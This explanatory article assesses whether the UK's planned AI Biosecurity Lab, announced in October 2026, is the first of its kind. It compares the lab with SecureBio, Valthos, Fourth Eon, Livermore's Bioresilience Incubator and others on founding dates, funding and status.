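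Size adds little to the UK lab's claim to be first. The incubator's projects were worth about $60 million a year when LLNL advertised the director's job, or roughly £45 million at October's exchange rate, which would come to about £225 million over five years. The UK lab, with £100 million of public money, would have more over the same period only if the companies' in-kind support, at most £200 million, was really worth more than £125 million.

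Other government bodies match the lab less well. AISI studies biological risks alongside many others. In the late 2010s IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme on software that predicts whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is dangerous, but the programme was a set of fixed-term research contracts. The European Commission's health emergency authority, HERA, dates from 2021 and prepares for crises of every kind, mostly without AI. Singapore's national programme for epidemic research, PREPARE, is similarly broad.

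China is harder to judge. Tianjin University has a well-known biosafety research centre, which helped write international guidelines for responsible biology in 2021, but it focuses more on policy than on AI. Chinese military and state laboratories publish little about biological defence, so nobody outside China can be sure that none of them has a dedicated AI unit. Any claim to be first in the world is therefore uncertain.

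Google DeepMind, one of the lab's partners, also announced a joint approach to "bioresilience" in July 2026 with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which described it in *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reported that DeepMind already had more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups. This is a programme within two companies, so it doesn't contradict the Cabinet Office's wording, but it makes the lab look less novel.

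The table compares the main candidates. SecureBio's total combines four grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* with the $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation.

| Organisation | Date | Purpose | Known funding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | Published its system in 2024 | Screening DNA orders | Donations | Swiss non-profit foundation |
| IBBIS | Began work in 2024 | DNA screening and standards | Grants | Non-profit in Geneva |
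| SecureBio | Active by 2024 | Early warning, and testing AI models | At least $26 million in grants | American non-profit |
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Founded in 2025 | AI for DNA screening and other safeguards | Use of GPT-Rosalind, paid for by OpenAI | Private research organisation |
| Valthos | Public since October 2025 | AI tools against biological attacks | $30 million from investors | American company |
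| Bioresilience Incubator | Active by mid-2026; GUIDE by 2022 | AI and experiments for detection and countermeasures | About $60 million a year | Part of a US national laboratory |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Announced in October 2026 | AI for detection and countermeasures | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in kind | Planned as an independent non-profit |

### Which version holds up?

The evidence supports the claim that the lab would be the first separate organisation a national government has founded specifically to apply AI to biosecurity. Fourth Eon and Valthos came first if non-government founders count, and Livermore has a strong case if the organisation need not be separate. Adding that the lab is a non-profit narrows the claim little, because no government seems to have set up a commercial equivalent.

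This narrower claim to be first is true, though less exciting. A separate organisation can hire and buy more freely than a unit inside a government laboratory, and a government founder can get access to UKHSA that an American start-up could not. But these advantages come from the lab's design, and would be just as valuable if other countries had already done the same thing.

The lab doesn't hold even this title yet, and another government could open a similar organisation before it starts work.

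Nobody quoted in the launch coverage disputed or defended the claim. Stan attributed it to the government without comment. The News International quoted Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesman on AI, who dismissed the whole AI package as a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy. It also quoted a director of the business group CBI, who welcomed the package's emphasis on security.

The lab can benefit from the organisations that came before it. Fourth Eon's methods, for example, might help it recognise dangerous sequences that match nothing on record. When the Department of Defense opened its supercomputer at Livermore, it intended to give allied countries access, so the lab could reasonably ask for time on the machine.
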